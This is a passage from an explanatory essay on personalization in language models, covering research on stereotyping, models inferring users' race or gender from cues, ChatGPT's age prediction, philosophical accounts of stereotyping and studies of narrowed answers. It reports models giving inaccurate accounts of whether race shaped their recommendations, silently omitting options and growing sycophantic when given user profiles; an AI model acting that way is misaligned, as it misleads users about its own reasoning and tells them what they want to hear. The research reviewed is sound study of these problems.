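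A high rate can occur even when a model uses personal evidence well. The weighted estimate above always pulls a person's answers some way towards the group average, since part of any unusual answer is probably noise. With two answers and equal variances, the estimate lies closer to the group average than the person's true rating does for about 61% of people. That figure is for a single question, and it rises when distance is measured across many questions at once. Zhong and colleagues also found that six of the seven models gave answers that varied less within groups than real people's did. A good estimator's answers would also vary less, for the same reason.

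The researchers define stereotyping as disregarding evidence about the individual. But in the profile condition, the models had no evidence about the person beyond the six attributes, so there was nothing for them to disregard. The study's permutation test shuffled the group labels 10,000 times and checked whether the models' answers were closer to the centroids of people's real groups than to those of shuffled ones. For five models, the answers were closer to the real groups on all six attributes. This is good evidence that the models used the profile, but it doesn't show that they stereotyped, because a model that guessed accurately would pass the same test.

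### Better evidence of stereotyping

Other results from the study support the charge of stereotyping more strongly. A careful guesser who knows only the labels would place the groups as far apart as they really are. Five of the seven models placed them further apart. Qwen2.5 72B made the differences between groups 1.46 times as large as in the human data, and QwQ 32B, a model trained to reason step by step before answering, made them 1.77 times as large. Aiming for accuracy cannot justify this exaggeration, which resembles what people ordinarily mean by a stereotype. GPT-5.1 had one of the highest homogenization rates but did not exaggerate group differences (its ratio was 0.95). QwQ exaggerated them the most, although its homogenization rate was well below GPT-5.1's.

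Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy fell from 0.599 to 0.550 when it was given a profile, yet its answers were closer to the group centroid than the person's own answers were in 69.4% of cases. Zhong and colleagues say this rules out the pursuit of accuracy as the cause. That conclusion is too strong, because an attempt to improve accuracy can fail. A drift towards the middle of every scale could also explain both results, since it would put the answers near most centroids but lose the pattern across questions that raises the correlation used to measure accuracy. Still, the case shows that moving answers towards the group's does not always make them more accurate for the person.

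A stricter test would give a model personal evidence that conflicts with the label and check whether its answers change as much as they should. The researchers came closest to this in a small preliminary experiment, in which they gave GPT-5.1 the profile along with statements drawn from the person's own survey answers, such as that the user strongly values family. The homogenization rate rose from 81.4% to 93.3%, although good use of personal evidence would normally make the answers more varied. GPT-5.1 may have treated the statements as further signs of the person's group, or the statements may have corrected some of its mistakes about the group. Accuracy figures could help distinguish between these explanations, but the researchers reported only homogenization.

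### Moving away from the average without reaching the person

Replacing the profile with a conversation lowered homogenization in all seven models, and to below 50% in five of them. For GPT-5.1, it dropped from 80.8% to 32.4%. Zhong and colleagues conclude that a conversation preserves individuality better than a list of demographic facts.

The accuracy figures don't support that conclusion. Five models were less accurate after a conversation than with a profile. Four (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-5.1) were less accurate than with no information at all, whether the conversation was about careers or investments. Their answers had moved away from the group average, but not towards the person's true ratings. In the worked example, where the group average is 6 and the person's true rating is 5, a guess of 9 is far from the average but less accurate than a guess of 6.

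The way the researchers made the conversations probably explains much of this. GPT-5 played each user, working from the person's demographic profile. In one conversation, a 57-year-old clerical worker in Serbia asks which short course would raise his pay fastest. The age, job and country belong to a real respondent, but GPT-5 made up the question, so it reveals nothing about how the real clerk answered the survey. A model that treats such details as evidence about the person will move away from the centroid in a more or less arbitrary direction.

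GPT-5.1's homogenization rate was 20.7% after conversations about careers and 44.1% after conversations about investments. The people and their values were the same in both conditions, so the subject of the conversation must have influenced the answers. The length of the conversation also mattered. In a test with 200 people and career conversations, GPT-5.1's rate was 85.1% after one turn, 80.5% after three and 23.6% after five, while Qwen2.5 72B's stayed above 70% throughout. The researchers attribute the fall in GPT-5.1's rate to the build-up of personal detail. That may well be right for real conversations, but most of the detail in these conversations was invented.

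Zhong and colleagues also used 80 real conversations from PRISM in which the users did reveal something about themselves. Three of the four models tested gave answers significantly further from the group centroids than when they were given a profile. But this check measured only distance from the centroids, not whether the answers were closer to what those users thought. To judge whether a personalized model has learned anything useful about an individual, a developer needs to check whether it predicts that person's views more accurately than the group centroid does.

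### Demographics compared with a person's own statements

Statements from real people give a fairer test of personal evidence. In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) turned the World Values Survey answers of about 93,000 people into sentences such as "I don't believe in life after death." They gave models up to 200 of a person's statements and asked them to predict that person's answers to other questions. Models had to pick the right side of a question in the easier version and the exact answer in the harder one.

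| Method of prediction | Right side | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no information | 54.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o, demographics only | 60.3% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o, 200 personal statements | 63.5% | 35.6% |
| Most common answer worldwide | 65.0% | 48.7% |
| Most common answer among similar respondents | 73.7% | 59.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after training, 200 personal statements | 74.7% | 60.6% |

The statements helped GPT-4o surprisingly little. With 50 of them, it picked the right side 60.6% of the time, almost exactly as often as with demographics alone. It predicted exact answers better from demographics than from 200 statements. In every condition, always giving the most common answer worldwide would have been more accurate.

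The statements still contained a good deal of information. A simple method, which predicted the most common answer among the respondents who shared the most statements with the person, was right 73.7% of the time. A small Llama model did slightly better after training on the survey. Jiang and colleagues also trained versions of it on one kind of information at a time. The version that used demographics picked the right side 67.4% of the time, and the version that used personal statements 73.5%. Demographics therefore improved accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points over predicting the most common answer worldwide, and personal statements by about 8.5.

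A model with plenty of personal evidence can thus do worse than the evidence allows, because it hasn't learned how answers to different questions correlate. GPT-4o is two years old, and newer models may use such statements better. Still, the experiment is a warning to developers who expect an assistant to understand a user just because her history is in the prompt. It also shows how weak indirect evidence is. In the worked example, two answers about the question at hand would get two thirds of the weight in the estimate, whereas 200 answers about other topics improved on the worldwide majority by less than ten points.

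Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, found a similar ranking across different kinds of judgement. Their main datasets covered American political opinions, hate speech, toxic chatbot conversations and moral questions. A language model read some of a rater's judgements and wrote a value profile, a short plain-language description of the values that would explain them. Another model then predicted the rater's remaining judgements from the profile, the original judgements or demographic facts. The researchers measured how much each reduced the prediction error compared with knowing nothing about the rater.

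The rater's own judgements helped most. Value profiles kept more than 70% of that benefit, in a form that a user could read and correct. Demographics generally gave a small, statistically insignificant gain, even when the model received all of a rater's demographic facts, which fits the weak result of profile prompts in PRISM-X. The exception was the survey of political opinions, where demographics beat value profiles because they included political affiliation. Political affiliation is an unusual demographic fact, since people choose a party partly because they agree with it.

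Adding demographics to a value profile generally gave the best predictions. The weighting formula also predicts this, because the group average keeps some weight as long as personal evidence is limited. So if accuracy is the only concern, and moral objections to using accurate generalizations are set aside, the results don't show that a system should discard a label once it knows something about the person.

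People fall into groups that share values, but these groups often cut across demographic lines. Sorensen and colleagues grouped raters by the value profile that best predicted their judgements. Using two groups kept 60% of the useful information for toxic conversations and 51% for political opinions. In both cases, eight groups predicted judgements about as well as a separate profile for each rater. Raters in the other two datasets were harder to divide into groups.

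People can also be grouped by the reasons they give. Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, cluster judgements by their written explanations where these exist, and treat demographic groups only as proxies for values. For the care request, this could separate two users who share a country and give the same answer to a yes-or-no question. One wants her mother to move in because she believes daughters owe their mothers that, and the other because a good nursing home costs more than she earns. If the local council offered to pay for the home, only the second might want to hear about it.

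## Guessing a user's group from cues, and when acting on the guess is wrong

People who ask an assistant about an ageing parent rarely begin by stating their nationality, religion and income. They are more likely to use a Yoruba word for "mother" or mention the temple their parents attend. Implicit personalization is when a model changes its answer based on what it infers about the user from cues like these. This is often welcome. If someone mentions a French shop, for example, a model can usefully guess where they live and give temperatures in Celsius. But a model could also infer from the mention of a temple that the mother will move in with the user, and base its whole answer on that assumption.

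### How race changes a recommendation

An early large test looked at two decisions with lasting effects, where to study and where to live. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, sent seven chatbot models about 120,000 artificial requests for American universities or for neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. Some requests gave no sign of the user's race. Others revealed it in one of three ways:

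- an explicit statement, such as "keep in mind, I am Black";
- a reference to something associated with a racial group, such as volunteering for an organization that mainly serves Black communities;
- grammar typical of a group's dialect.

The researchers then used official statistics to work out how many people of the user's race, g, studied or lived in the set of recommended places, R:

mean share(R, g) = (1/|R|) × Σ (people of race g in r) / (all people in r), summed over the places r in R

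If a model recommends two neighbourhoods to a Black user, one 10% Black and the other 30% Black, the mean Black share across the two is 20%.

Explicit statements raised this share considerably for Black, Hispanic and Asian users. References to things associated with these groups had a smaller but consistently significant effect, although these users had not asked the model to consider race. Dialect had a minimal effect that only occasionally reached significance. The dialect test varied little besides grammar, so it is weaker evidence about vocabulary or slang.

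The models also described places differently. When requests differed only in dialect, the models told Black users more about subways and buses and Asian users more about access by car, though all had stated the same transport needs. This evidence is weaker than the shares, because a search for each group's most distinctive words will always find some, and a few may be due to chance.

Stating a race didn't guarantee good recommendations for people who wanted it taken into account. A Black user who wanted to live among other Black people would have learned of very few such places from Llama 3.1 70B. The neighbourhoods it recommended to Black users were home to only 7.8% of the three cities' Black residents, compared with over half for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

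### A default that already suits some users

After each set of recommendations, the researchers asked whether the user's race had influenced it. The table shows the mean share of residents of the user's race in the neighbourhoods that one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, recommended.

| User's race | No cue in the request | Cue present, reply denied influence | Cue present, reply admitted influence |
|---|---|---|---|
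| White | 42.6% | 42.4% | 50.0% |
| Black | 12.5% | 17.1% | 36.5% |
| Hispanic | 32.6% | 38.7% | 47.2% |
| Asian | 9.9% | 12.9% | 17.5% |

White users received similar recommendations whether or not they revealed their race, except in the rare cases where the reply included a statement that race had influenced it. Recommendations for other groups moved further from the default as the cues became stronger. Removing every cue therefore gives everyone roughly the answer a White user gets. Kantharuban and colleagues conclude that other users have to disclose more about themselves, and do more work, to get an answer that fits them.

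The study measured who lives in a place, not whether the user would be happy there, and no real users took part. A Black family may care more about a short commute than about the race of their neighbours, and the default answer could then serve them well. But the results undermine a common defence of ignoring identity, that doing so avoids assumptions about the user. Jeripity Venkata's finding that models gave individualist advice to people in almost every country is further evidence against that defence.

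### Guesses that the answers don't reveal

The middle column of the table shows why users cannot rely on asking a model whether race affected its answer. Even when a model denied that race had played a part, the neighbourhoods it had recommended to Black users had a higher share of Black residents than the default ones. Most of the gaps in these cases were only a few percentage points, and some were negligible. In GPT-4o Mini's university recommendations for Black users, for instance, the share was 11.2% with or without a cue. When users had revealed their race only indirectly, the models admitted an influence at most 7.7% of the time.

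A denial of this kind needn't be a lie. A model produces its explanation as it does any other text, and the explanation is not a record of how it computed the recommendations. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, therefore examined the activations of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact from the activations. They trained the probes on introductions in which a user did or did not state their age, gender, race or socioeconomic status, then applied them to later points in a conversation.

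The study used 14,000 conversations composed from templates. Each had an introduction followed by six rounds of requests about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some conversations mentioned neutral things, such as bread, and others mentioned things stereotypically associated with a group, such as miso soup with Asian people. When the user had not stated a race, Gemma's probe predicted "Asian" in 7.4% of neutral conversations and 98.8% of those with Asian stereotypes. For Llama, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%.

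The models hardly ever stated such a guess directly, naming the stereotyped group in no more than 2% of cases when the user asked, "What is my race?" Indirect requests revealed more about their guesses. After a conversation containing Asian stereotypes, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop when asked for a story about a festival "from my culture."

Users could reduce these effects by stating their identity, but could not always remove them. Llama's probe gave the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time when a user's interests clashed with their stated gender. For some groups, including White and non-binary users, Gemma's probe predicted the stereotyped group more often than the stated one. Only Gemma's answers to indirect questions consistently mentioned the wrong gender more often, with increases of 7.8% to 26.3%.

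A probe can find information that a model never uses. Miso soup and Asian people often appear together in writing, so a probe might be detecting the subject of the conversation instead of a conclusion about the user. The age probes for Llama and Gemma drifted towards "child" even in neutral conversations, which is a sign of this problem. The changed answers to indirect questions are better evidence that the inferences matter, but those changes were smaller and less consistent.

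### Correcting a guess inside the model

The same probes offer a way to intervene. A trained probe has a list of weights, w_g, for each group g. Neplenbroek and colleagues multiplied the weights for a chosen group by a factor N and added them to the model's activations, h, at several layers:

h′ = h + N w_g

When they chose the group that the user had stated, the model ranked it as the most likely in more than 77% of conversations, and for many groups, it did so in every conversation. The stated identity also appeared more often in the answers, which isn't always desirable, because a user who has mentioned being 70 may not want to hear about it in every reply. When N was too large, the output was only the group's name.

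Steering the models towards "no information" mostly failed for users who had not stated an identity. Answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group more often than before. The method can therefore reinforce what a user has said, but developers can't use it to stop a model from guessing about a user who hasn't stated an identity.

### Why real conversations give a different picture

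Few people spend six rounds in a row asking about things that fit one stereotype. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used real conversations, 8,011 from PRISM and 26,521 from a second dataset with participants in India and the United States. They added questions about salaries, benefits, medical care, law and politics to the end of each conversation, and compared the answers from three models with up to 27 billion parameters.

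Differences between demographic groups were often statistically significant but very small. Where the salary recommendations differed significantly, the gap between the two most distinct groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. In the other four areas, the most distinct groups received different answers to at most two questions out of 50. Individual conversations changed the recommended salary by much more, up to $20,000.

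The models also had trouble working out who the users were. The researchers asked Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, to guess seven attributes from each PRISM conversation. It did better than a baseline that always named the most common group on only two of the seven, gender and English proficiency. For ethnicity, it scored 68.4 and the baseline scored 73.2.

The subject of the conversation predicted the advice best. Users who had discussed luxury travel received higher salary recommendations than users who had discussed a job search or a tight budget, although they asked the same question about the job. Gemma's recommendations for two users who had discussed the same subject differed by $1,483 on average if they belonged to the same demographic group and by $1,508 if they didn't. For users who had discussed different subjects, the average differences were $1,677 within a group and $1,681 between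 groups.

Advice can still differ between groups because they tend to discuss different topics. Younger people are more likely to talk about looking for work, so they receive slightly lower salary recommendations on average, even if the model has drawn no conclusion about their age. European and American users talk more about pets, and conversations about pets make a model more likely to recommend seeing a doctor. But topics explain only part of the small group differences. Adding them to a statistical model of the advice typically reduced the influence of demographic attributes by about 15%.

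These results should ease some of the concerns that the earlier probes raised, at least for short histories. They also show a problem that a ban on guessing wouldn't solve. Ratto and colleagues would forbid a system to infer protected identities that a user hasn't provided, but a model could follow that rule and still tell a job seeker to ask for less money. Telling the models to ignore the user's characteristics helped only with political questions. The experiment was limited in that each model saw one conversation, whereas an assistant with memory may have months of them, and the final question was unrelated to what came before. The answers were also just a yes, a no or a number, so they couldn't contain the assumptions that a page of family advice can.

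### What models guess when asked to

*DAIQ* (Panda, Patel and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of models. It gave 18 models 212 questions with no demographic clues, such as "What should I know before going on a cruise?", and instructed them to infer who had written each one. The only good answer was to decline, which GPT-5 nearly always did. GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 guessed almost every time. Size did not explain the difference, since some small models declined more often than large ones.

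When the models guessed, they mostly described the author as male, White, well off, urban and highly educated. But they tended to guess that the author was a woman when a question was about caregiving, supporting patients or planning for a household. A model with this tendency might assume that the request about the mother came from a daughter, and that the daughter will do the caring.

The experiment doesn't show how often models make such guesses in ordinary use, because the prompt told them to. Panda and colleagues therefore compared ordinary answers from three models with their answers to the same questions when the author's gender was specified. The ordinary answers were slightly closer to those written for the gender that the model had guessed. For questions that GPT-4.1 Mini attributed to men, the average distance was 0.93 from the version for men and 0.96 from the version for women.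 This might mean that the model had adapted its answers to a male user without saying so. It might also mean that specifying a gender changes an answer less when the model already associates that gender with the question, whatever the reason for the association.

A further instruction to decline when the evidence was insufficient almost eliminated guesses about gender and race. This is an easy improvement for systems that state such guesses. It is less clear whether the instruction changes unstated guesses, because models rarely named a user's race even when the probes could detect one.

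### How ChatGPT predicts a user's age

ChatGPT uses a separate model to estimate whether an account belongs to someone under 18, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). If the user is probably under 18, or if OpenAI is unsure, the account gets extra protections, such as limits on graphic violence and romantic role play.

OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, lists some of the signals the company uses to predict a user's age, including the general topics a person discusses, the times of day when they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. The prediction can change over time, and it can override the date of birth a user gave when signing up. An adult moved into the teenage version receives an email and a prompt to verify their age.

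Users can see the resulting age category in their settings but cannot edit their date of birth there. To correct the category, they verify their age through Persona, an outside company that asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. OpenAI says that Persona deletes these within seven days and that OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age. It also says it stops predicting a user's age once they have verified it. Verification is not available for every account, but adults can use it at any time if an updated prediction has moved them out of the adult version.

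Age prediction makes errors in both directions. Keegan, in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the system mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes the opposite error, with adults stuck in the teenage version and worried about their privacy if they verify their age. Even a small error rate among adults can affect many people, because most users are adults. If 100 of every 1,000 accounts belonged to minors, and the system detected 88 of them but also wrongly flagged 5% of the 900 adults, then 45 of the 133 flagged accounts, or about a third, would belong to adults.

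The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, reports a more basic failure, in which accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version, even when testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. The testers sent 982 prompts over a week, with references to middle school, puberty and homework, according to The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an ‘unacceptable risk’ to young users*. OpenAI has disputed the assessment, but the objection reported in Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children* concerned the timing of the parental control tests, not age prediction. A week may be too short for an age-prediction system that relies on usage over time.

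Whatever the cause, it is odd for a system to consider what time someone logs in but not act when they plainly state their age. OpenAI has a reason to check a claim to be an adult, because a false one removes protections. A sensible rule would require much less evidence for a claim to be 13, because a false one only adds protections, and an adult who made it as a joke could reverse the change.

### What can be wrong with a guess about a person

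Age prediction is easier to defend than a guess about race or religion because it protects children, tells users the result and gives adults some way to appeal. None of this applies when a model silently recommends different neighbourhoods depending on a user's race. But these differences don't explain what, if anything, is wrong with the guess itself, and philosophers have given different answers.

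The legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson starts from the complaint that stereotyping fails to treat people as individuals. He argues that we can use statistics about a person's group and still treat them as an individual. Treating them as an individual requires giving reasonable weight to any relevant and reasonably available evidence of how they have shaped their own life. It also requires not judging their choices in a way that belittles their ability to make them.

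This account clearly rules out some answers to the care request. If a user writes that she has visited three nursing homes, and the assistant still plans a move because she wrote in Hindi, it has ignored evidence about her own choices. If it tells her that a family like hers would never accept a nursing home, it treats her as someone who can only follow a custom. The account is less clear when she has said nothing relevant, because the assistant then has no evidence to ignore. Whether it has wronged her largely depends on whether evidence counts as available when the assistant could get it by asking one question.

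The philosopher Erin Beeghly doubts that failing to treat people as individuals can explain everything that is wrong with stereotyping. In her pluralist view, stereotyping is sometimes harmless and is wrong for different reasons in different cases. The examples in these experiments fit that view well. Sending Black users to Black neighbourhoods is troubling partly because of redlining, in which lenders and others denied minorities housing and services outside certain areas of American cities. Assuming that a daughter will care for her mother is troubling because, even if the assumption is accurate in most families, advice that takes it for granted helps to keep daughters in that role.

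Rima Basu goes further and argues that a belief can wrong a person even if it rests on good evidence and nobody acts on it, because people have a claim on how others think of them as well as on how others treat them. If someone at a club assumes a Black member is a waiter, the club's staffing figures may support the assumption, but on this view the member still has grounds for complaint. Critics reply that only evidence should determine what we believe, and that the member's real complaint is about being addressed as a waiter.

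Basu's argument is hard to apply directly to a language model, because it is doubtful that a model holds beliefs of the kind that can be morally wrong. A probe that can read "Asian" from a model's activations doesn't settle whether it does. The salary results suggest that this question may not be the most urgent, because a young job seeker can lose money even if the model doesn't represent their age at all. The people who build and deploy the system are responsible for that harm, and they can find the problem only by comparing the advice that different users receive.

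These arguments don't mean that a model should always ignore a user's group. Kantharuban and colleagues describe two imperfect options when it is unclear whether the user wants their identity to count. If the model acts on race, it may discriminate or be wrong, since people of any background can like Japanese films. If it ignores race, it denies some users a service that others get automatically because the default already fits them. They think models should use identity only when the user wants them to, and should be open about it whenever they do. This is a reasonable aim, but being open is difficult while models' explanations of their own answers remain unreliable.

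### When every group gains from disclosing

The computer scientists Vinith Suriyakumar, Marzyeh Ghassemi and Berk Ustun proposed a more exact test for systems that use group attributes to make predictions, for example in medicine. Let R_g(h) be the error rate of model h for members of group g. Let h_0 be a generic model that ignores the attribute, and h_g the model that members of group g get when they report it. Fair use of the attribute requires two things of every group g:

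R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h_0)

R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h_k), for every other group k

The first condition means no group does worse by reporting its attribute than it would with the generic model. The second means no group would do better by claiming to be another. A system can improve average accuracy and still fail either condition for a particular group, so a developer has to check each group separately.

Suppose an assistant has users from two equally large groups. In group A, 70% want help with moving their mother in, and in group B, 20% do. Everyone else wants a comparison of care options. Overall, 55% of users want the comparison, so it is the best single default. The table shows how many users each approach misreads.

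| Approach | Group A | Group B | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison for everyone | 70% | 20% | 45% |
| Answer chosen by stated group | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| Answer chosen by guessed group, with 90% of guesses right | 34% | 26% | 30% |

Using the stated group meets both conditions. Group A gains a great deal, group B loses nothing, and each would do worse with the other's answer. But group B also gains nothing, so if every group that discloses its attribute should benefit, the assistant has no reason to collect group B's attribute.

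Guessing fails the first condition. It misreads far fewer people overall than the default, but it raises the share of group B users who are misread from 20% to 26%, because the assistant mistakes one in ten group B users for members of group A. Greater accuracy would shrink this increase, but only perfect accuracy would remove it. So in this example, letting people disclose their group is better for both groups than guessing it.

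Treating the condition as a veto is open to a serious objection. The default already suited group B, so a rule that nobody may be made worse off protects an advantage B never had a special claim to. If guessing were the only alternative, it would be hard to justify leaving group A with a 70% error rate to keep B's at 20%. Voluntary disclosure avoids this choice, although it leaves group A with the extra work that Kantharuban and colleagues complain about. A setting that people fill in once would keep that work fairly small.

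The conditions also protect each group as a whole but not every member. The 30% of group A who want a comparison would get one by default, but they lose it when they state their group. This loss can fall mainly on one part of the group. Suppose that half of A's users are sons, 95% of whom want their mother to move in, and half are daughters, 45% of whom want this, perhaps because they expect to do most of the work. The figure for the whole group is still 70%. Using the group's answer cuts the error rate for sons from 95% to 5% but raises it for daughters from 45% to 55%. A developer who checked only groups A and B would see a large improvement and miss that daughters were worse off.

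### A stated, an inferred and a mistaken identity

A user might write, "We're a Nigerian family living in Leeds, and my mother can no longer live alone. What should I do?" The user probably mentioned her family's origin because she thought it relevant, so the answer shouldn't ignore it, but she hasn't said it should decide the matter. The assistant can put living together near the top, along with what the local council offers to carers at home, and still include other arrangements. If she adds that the family has agreed on a nursing home, that is far better evidence of what they want than the label "Nigerian", and an assistant that kept planning for her mother to move in would fail Eidelson's first requirement.

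An assistant should be more cautious about using a detail that a user mentioned only in passing. For example, a user might say she is Nigerian while asking about visa rules, then ask about her mother a month later. She didn't mention her nationality to guide advice about her family, but an assistant with memory could easily use it for both questions.

Suppose the same user mentions no country but calls her mother "Màmá mi", which is Yoruba. The assistant may well guess her background correctly. Offering to continue in Yoruba would do little harm, because she can see what the assistant has assumed and easily decline. Including living together among the options would also be fine, since a good answer should do that for everyone. The guess becomes objectionable when the assistant uses it to leave something out. If the answer omits nursing homes, she cannot tell that another user would have read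 about them, and if she asks whether her background was the reason, the assistant may simply deny it.

The same is true of a guess about gender. Asked for help with a parent's care, an assistant might give a user it takes for a daughter a weekly rota with her name in every slot, but give her brother a list of agencies in reply to the same words. None of these experiments tested care requests, so it is unclear how often this happens. Acting on the guess would be wrong even if daughters do provide most care, because she may need to discuss how to divide the work.

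Guessing the wrong group does further harm. An Englishman might use the Yoruba phrase when asking about his mother-in-law because his wife uses it. If he is in group B in the example and the assistant assumes he is in group A, the chance that it misreads him rises from 20% to 80%. He can correct the assistant, but the correction has to last, and Gemma's answers show that later cues can outweigh an identity the user has already stated.

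ChatGPT's age prediction is a useful model in some respects. It notifies adults when an updated prediction has moved them into the teenage version, shows the category in their settings and lets them dispute it. But asking users to prove their culture or religion, as they would their age, would be absurd, and their own word should be enough. Correcting the label also would not help every user whom the assistant misreads. A Nigerian woman who wants a nursing home for her mother could be misread because of her country even though her settings list it correctly.

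## Whether personalization narrows what users see and think

An assistant that understands a user correctly can still serve her badly if it tells her only what she already thinks. Suppose an assistant remembers a user saying that her mother will move in with her. Over the next year, it could stop mentioning day centres and nursing homes, and side with her whenever she describes an argument with her brother about who does the work of caring for their mother. She could become more certain that no decent family would use a nursing home.

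Personalization could narrow the options an assistant presents, make it agree with users more, or change users' opinions. Critics often treat these as one problem, but each can happen without the others. If a woman asks about caring for her mother, the assistant might describe only ways of caring at home and still tell her that she was unfair to her brother. Or it might list every option and agree with everything she says. Her opinions might stay the same whatever the assistant does, because she also talks to her brother, her friends and her mother's doctor. Evidence that answers have narrowed therefore doesn't show that the model agrees with users more, and neither finding shows that users' views have changed.

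### Filter bubbles and echo chambers

The activist Eli Pariser made the worry famous in his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*. He argued that sites such as Google and Facebook predict what each person wants to see and show them more of it, so everyone ends up with their own version of the news. In one example, two friends searched for "BP" during the Gulf of Mexico oil spill. One got news about the spill and the other got information for investors. Pariser thought this was worse than reading a partisan newspaper, because each person is alone in their bubble, never chose to enter it and cannot see how the filter works.

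The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Echo chambers and epistemic bubbles* (2020), distinguishes two situations that people often confuse. People in an epistemic bubble don't come across relevant information and arguments, while people in an echo chamber have learned to distrust everyone outside it. New evidence can burst a bubble, but members of an echo chamber may take the same evidence as further proof that outsiders are lying.

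Pariser's filter mostly produces bubbles, because it leaves things out. A personalized assistant could do the same by never mentioning nursing homes. It would help build an echo chamber if it made the daughter distrust her brother, for example by telling her that he suggests nursing homes only because he wants the inheritance. An assistant that sides with her in every argument could start doing this, though the experiments below did not measure whether models make users distrust other people.

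Large experiments on social media have tested whether changing what people see changes what they think. During the 2020 American election campaign, Brendan Nyhan and other researchers working with Meta ran an experiment with about 23,000 Facebook users. They cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for some of these users, who then saw more from the other side. The users' attitudes, including their dislike of the opposing party and their belief in false claims, did not measurably change. In a related experiment, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the personalized feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones for three months. This changed what people saw and reduced the time they spent on the platforms, but had no significant effect on political polarization.

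These results count against a simple version of Pariser's thesis, in which people's views change quickly when their feeds do. However, the participants had already used personalized feeds for years, and removing a cause doesn't always undo its effects. In a 2023 experiment on X by Germain Gauthier and colleagues, switching people from the chronological to the algorithmic feed moved some of their political opinions in a conservative direction, but switching others back to the chronological feed had no comparable effect. On average, X's algorithm moved people in the same direction, which is different from isolating each person with their own views.

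An assistant could influence users more than a feed does, because it writes the answer itself instead of selecting from posts that other people have written, so the user may see no competing source. Its influence could also be weaker, because the user can ask it for the other side at any time.

### Whether answers leave out useful options

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models with a set of measures called PRISK. Each model answered with no information about the user, with a profile, with extracts from past conversations, or with both. The profiles covered ten attributes, such as age, profession, health and preferences, and the past conversations were synthetic.

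PRISK measures the range of content, agreement with the user, and irrelevant personalization. For example, when a profile described a retired police officer, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained gross domestic product but then compared it to a city's crime statistics. A language model scored responses for irrelevant personalization, with 100 meaning none. Scores were almost perfect without a profile but fell to 86.3 for GPT-5.4, 26.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 10.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro when the models were given one.

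To measure narrowing, the researchers combined 50 user profiles with 100 requests for advice. They pooled all the options that a model suggested to any of these users, then identified which ones would be useful to each user. If A is the set of options useful to a user and C is the set that an answer includes, then

useful-item recall = |C ∩ A| / |A|

If ten care arrangements would be useful to a family and the answer mentions four, recall is 40%. The table shows recall for four models and their scores for resisting sycophancy, where 100 means the judge found no sycophancy. The last row averages the published figures for all 13 models.

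| Model | Recall, no information | Recall, profile | Recall, profile and memory | Resistance to sycophancy, no information | Resistance, profile | Resistance, profile and memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.4 | 34.2 | 35.1 | 76.2 | 10.3 | 20.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.2 | 40.1 | 34.8 | 49.0 | 1.2 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3 | 37.0 | 22.1 | 55.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 77.8 | 50.4 | 48.9 | 100 | 46.5 | 44.9 |
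| All 13 models | 81.3 | 43.5 | 39.6 | 86.9 | 30.9 | 25.3 |

The size of the drop in recall is uncertain. In a separate statistical analysis of 800 results, Wang and colleagues estimated that a profile lowered recall by 0.055 and that memory lowered it by 0.025. If recall runs from 0 to 1 in that analysis, these are losses of 5.5 and 2.5 percentage points. The loss for profiles is hard to reconcile with the drop of about 38 points in the main results. In the paper's ten sample cases from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the personalized answers covered on average about 71% as many options as the generic ones, and one covered more.

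Lower recall isn't always worse for the user. An answer that explains the four best options well may help a tired carer more than one that lists all ten. It is more worrying that the models' omissions depended on attributes such as gender, age and physical health, even though PRISK counts an omission only if the option would have been useful to that user. Brevity alone wouldn't explain why a model mentioned paid carers less often to women who could use them.

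PRISK can therefore support the claim that personalization narrows answers, but it provides no evidence about users' views, because no users took part. It also tests only single answers, so it can't show a filter bubble, which requires the same options to stay missing over time. A user who receives four options today may ask for more tomorrow.

### Whether models agree with users more

There is stronger evidence that models agree with users more when given information about them. When Wang and colleagues reversed the preference stated in a profile, 94.8% of the answers they tested switched sides. Little else had changed, so the preference must have caused most of those answers. Following the preference is sycophancy if the user asked for a neutral assessment, but good personalization if she asked which option suited her.

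In a study by Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, 38 American students took their ordinary questions to a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models these conversations, or short memory profiles drawn from them, and asked for advice on ten personal conflicts. All ten came from a Reddit forum, where members had decided that the writer was in the wrong. The researchers counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the writer was even partly at fault.

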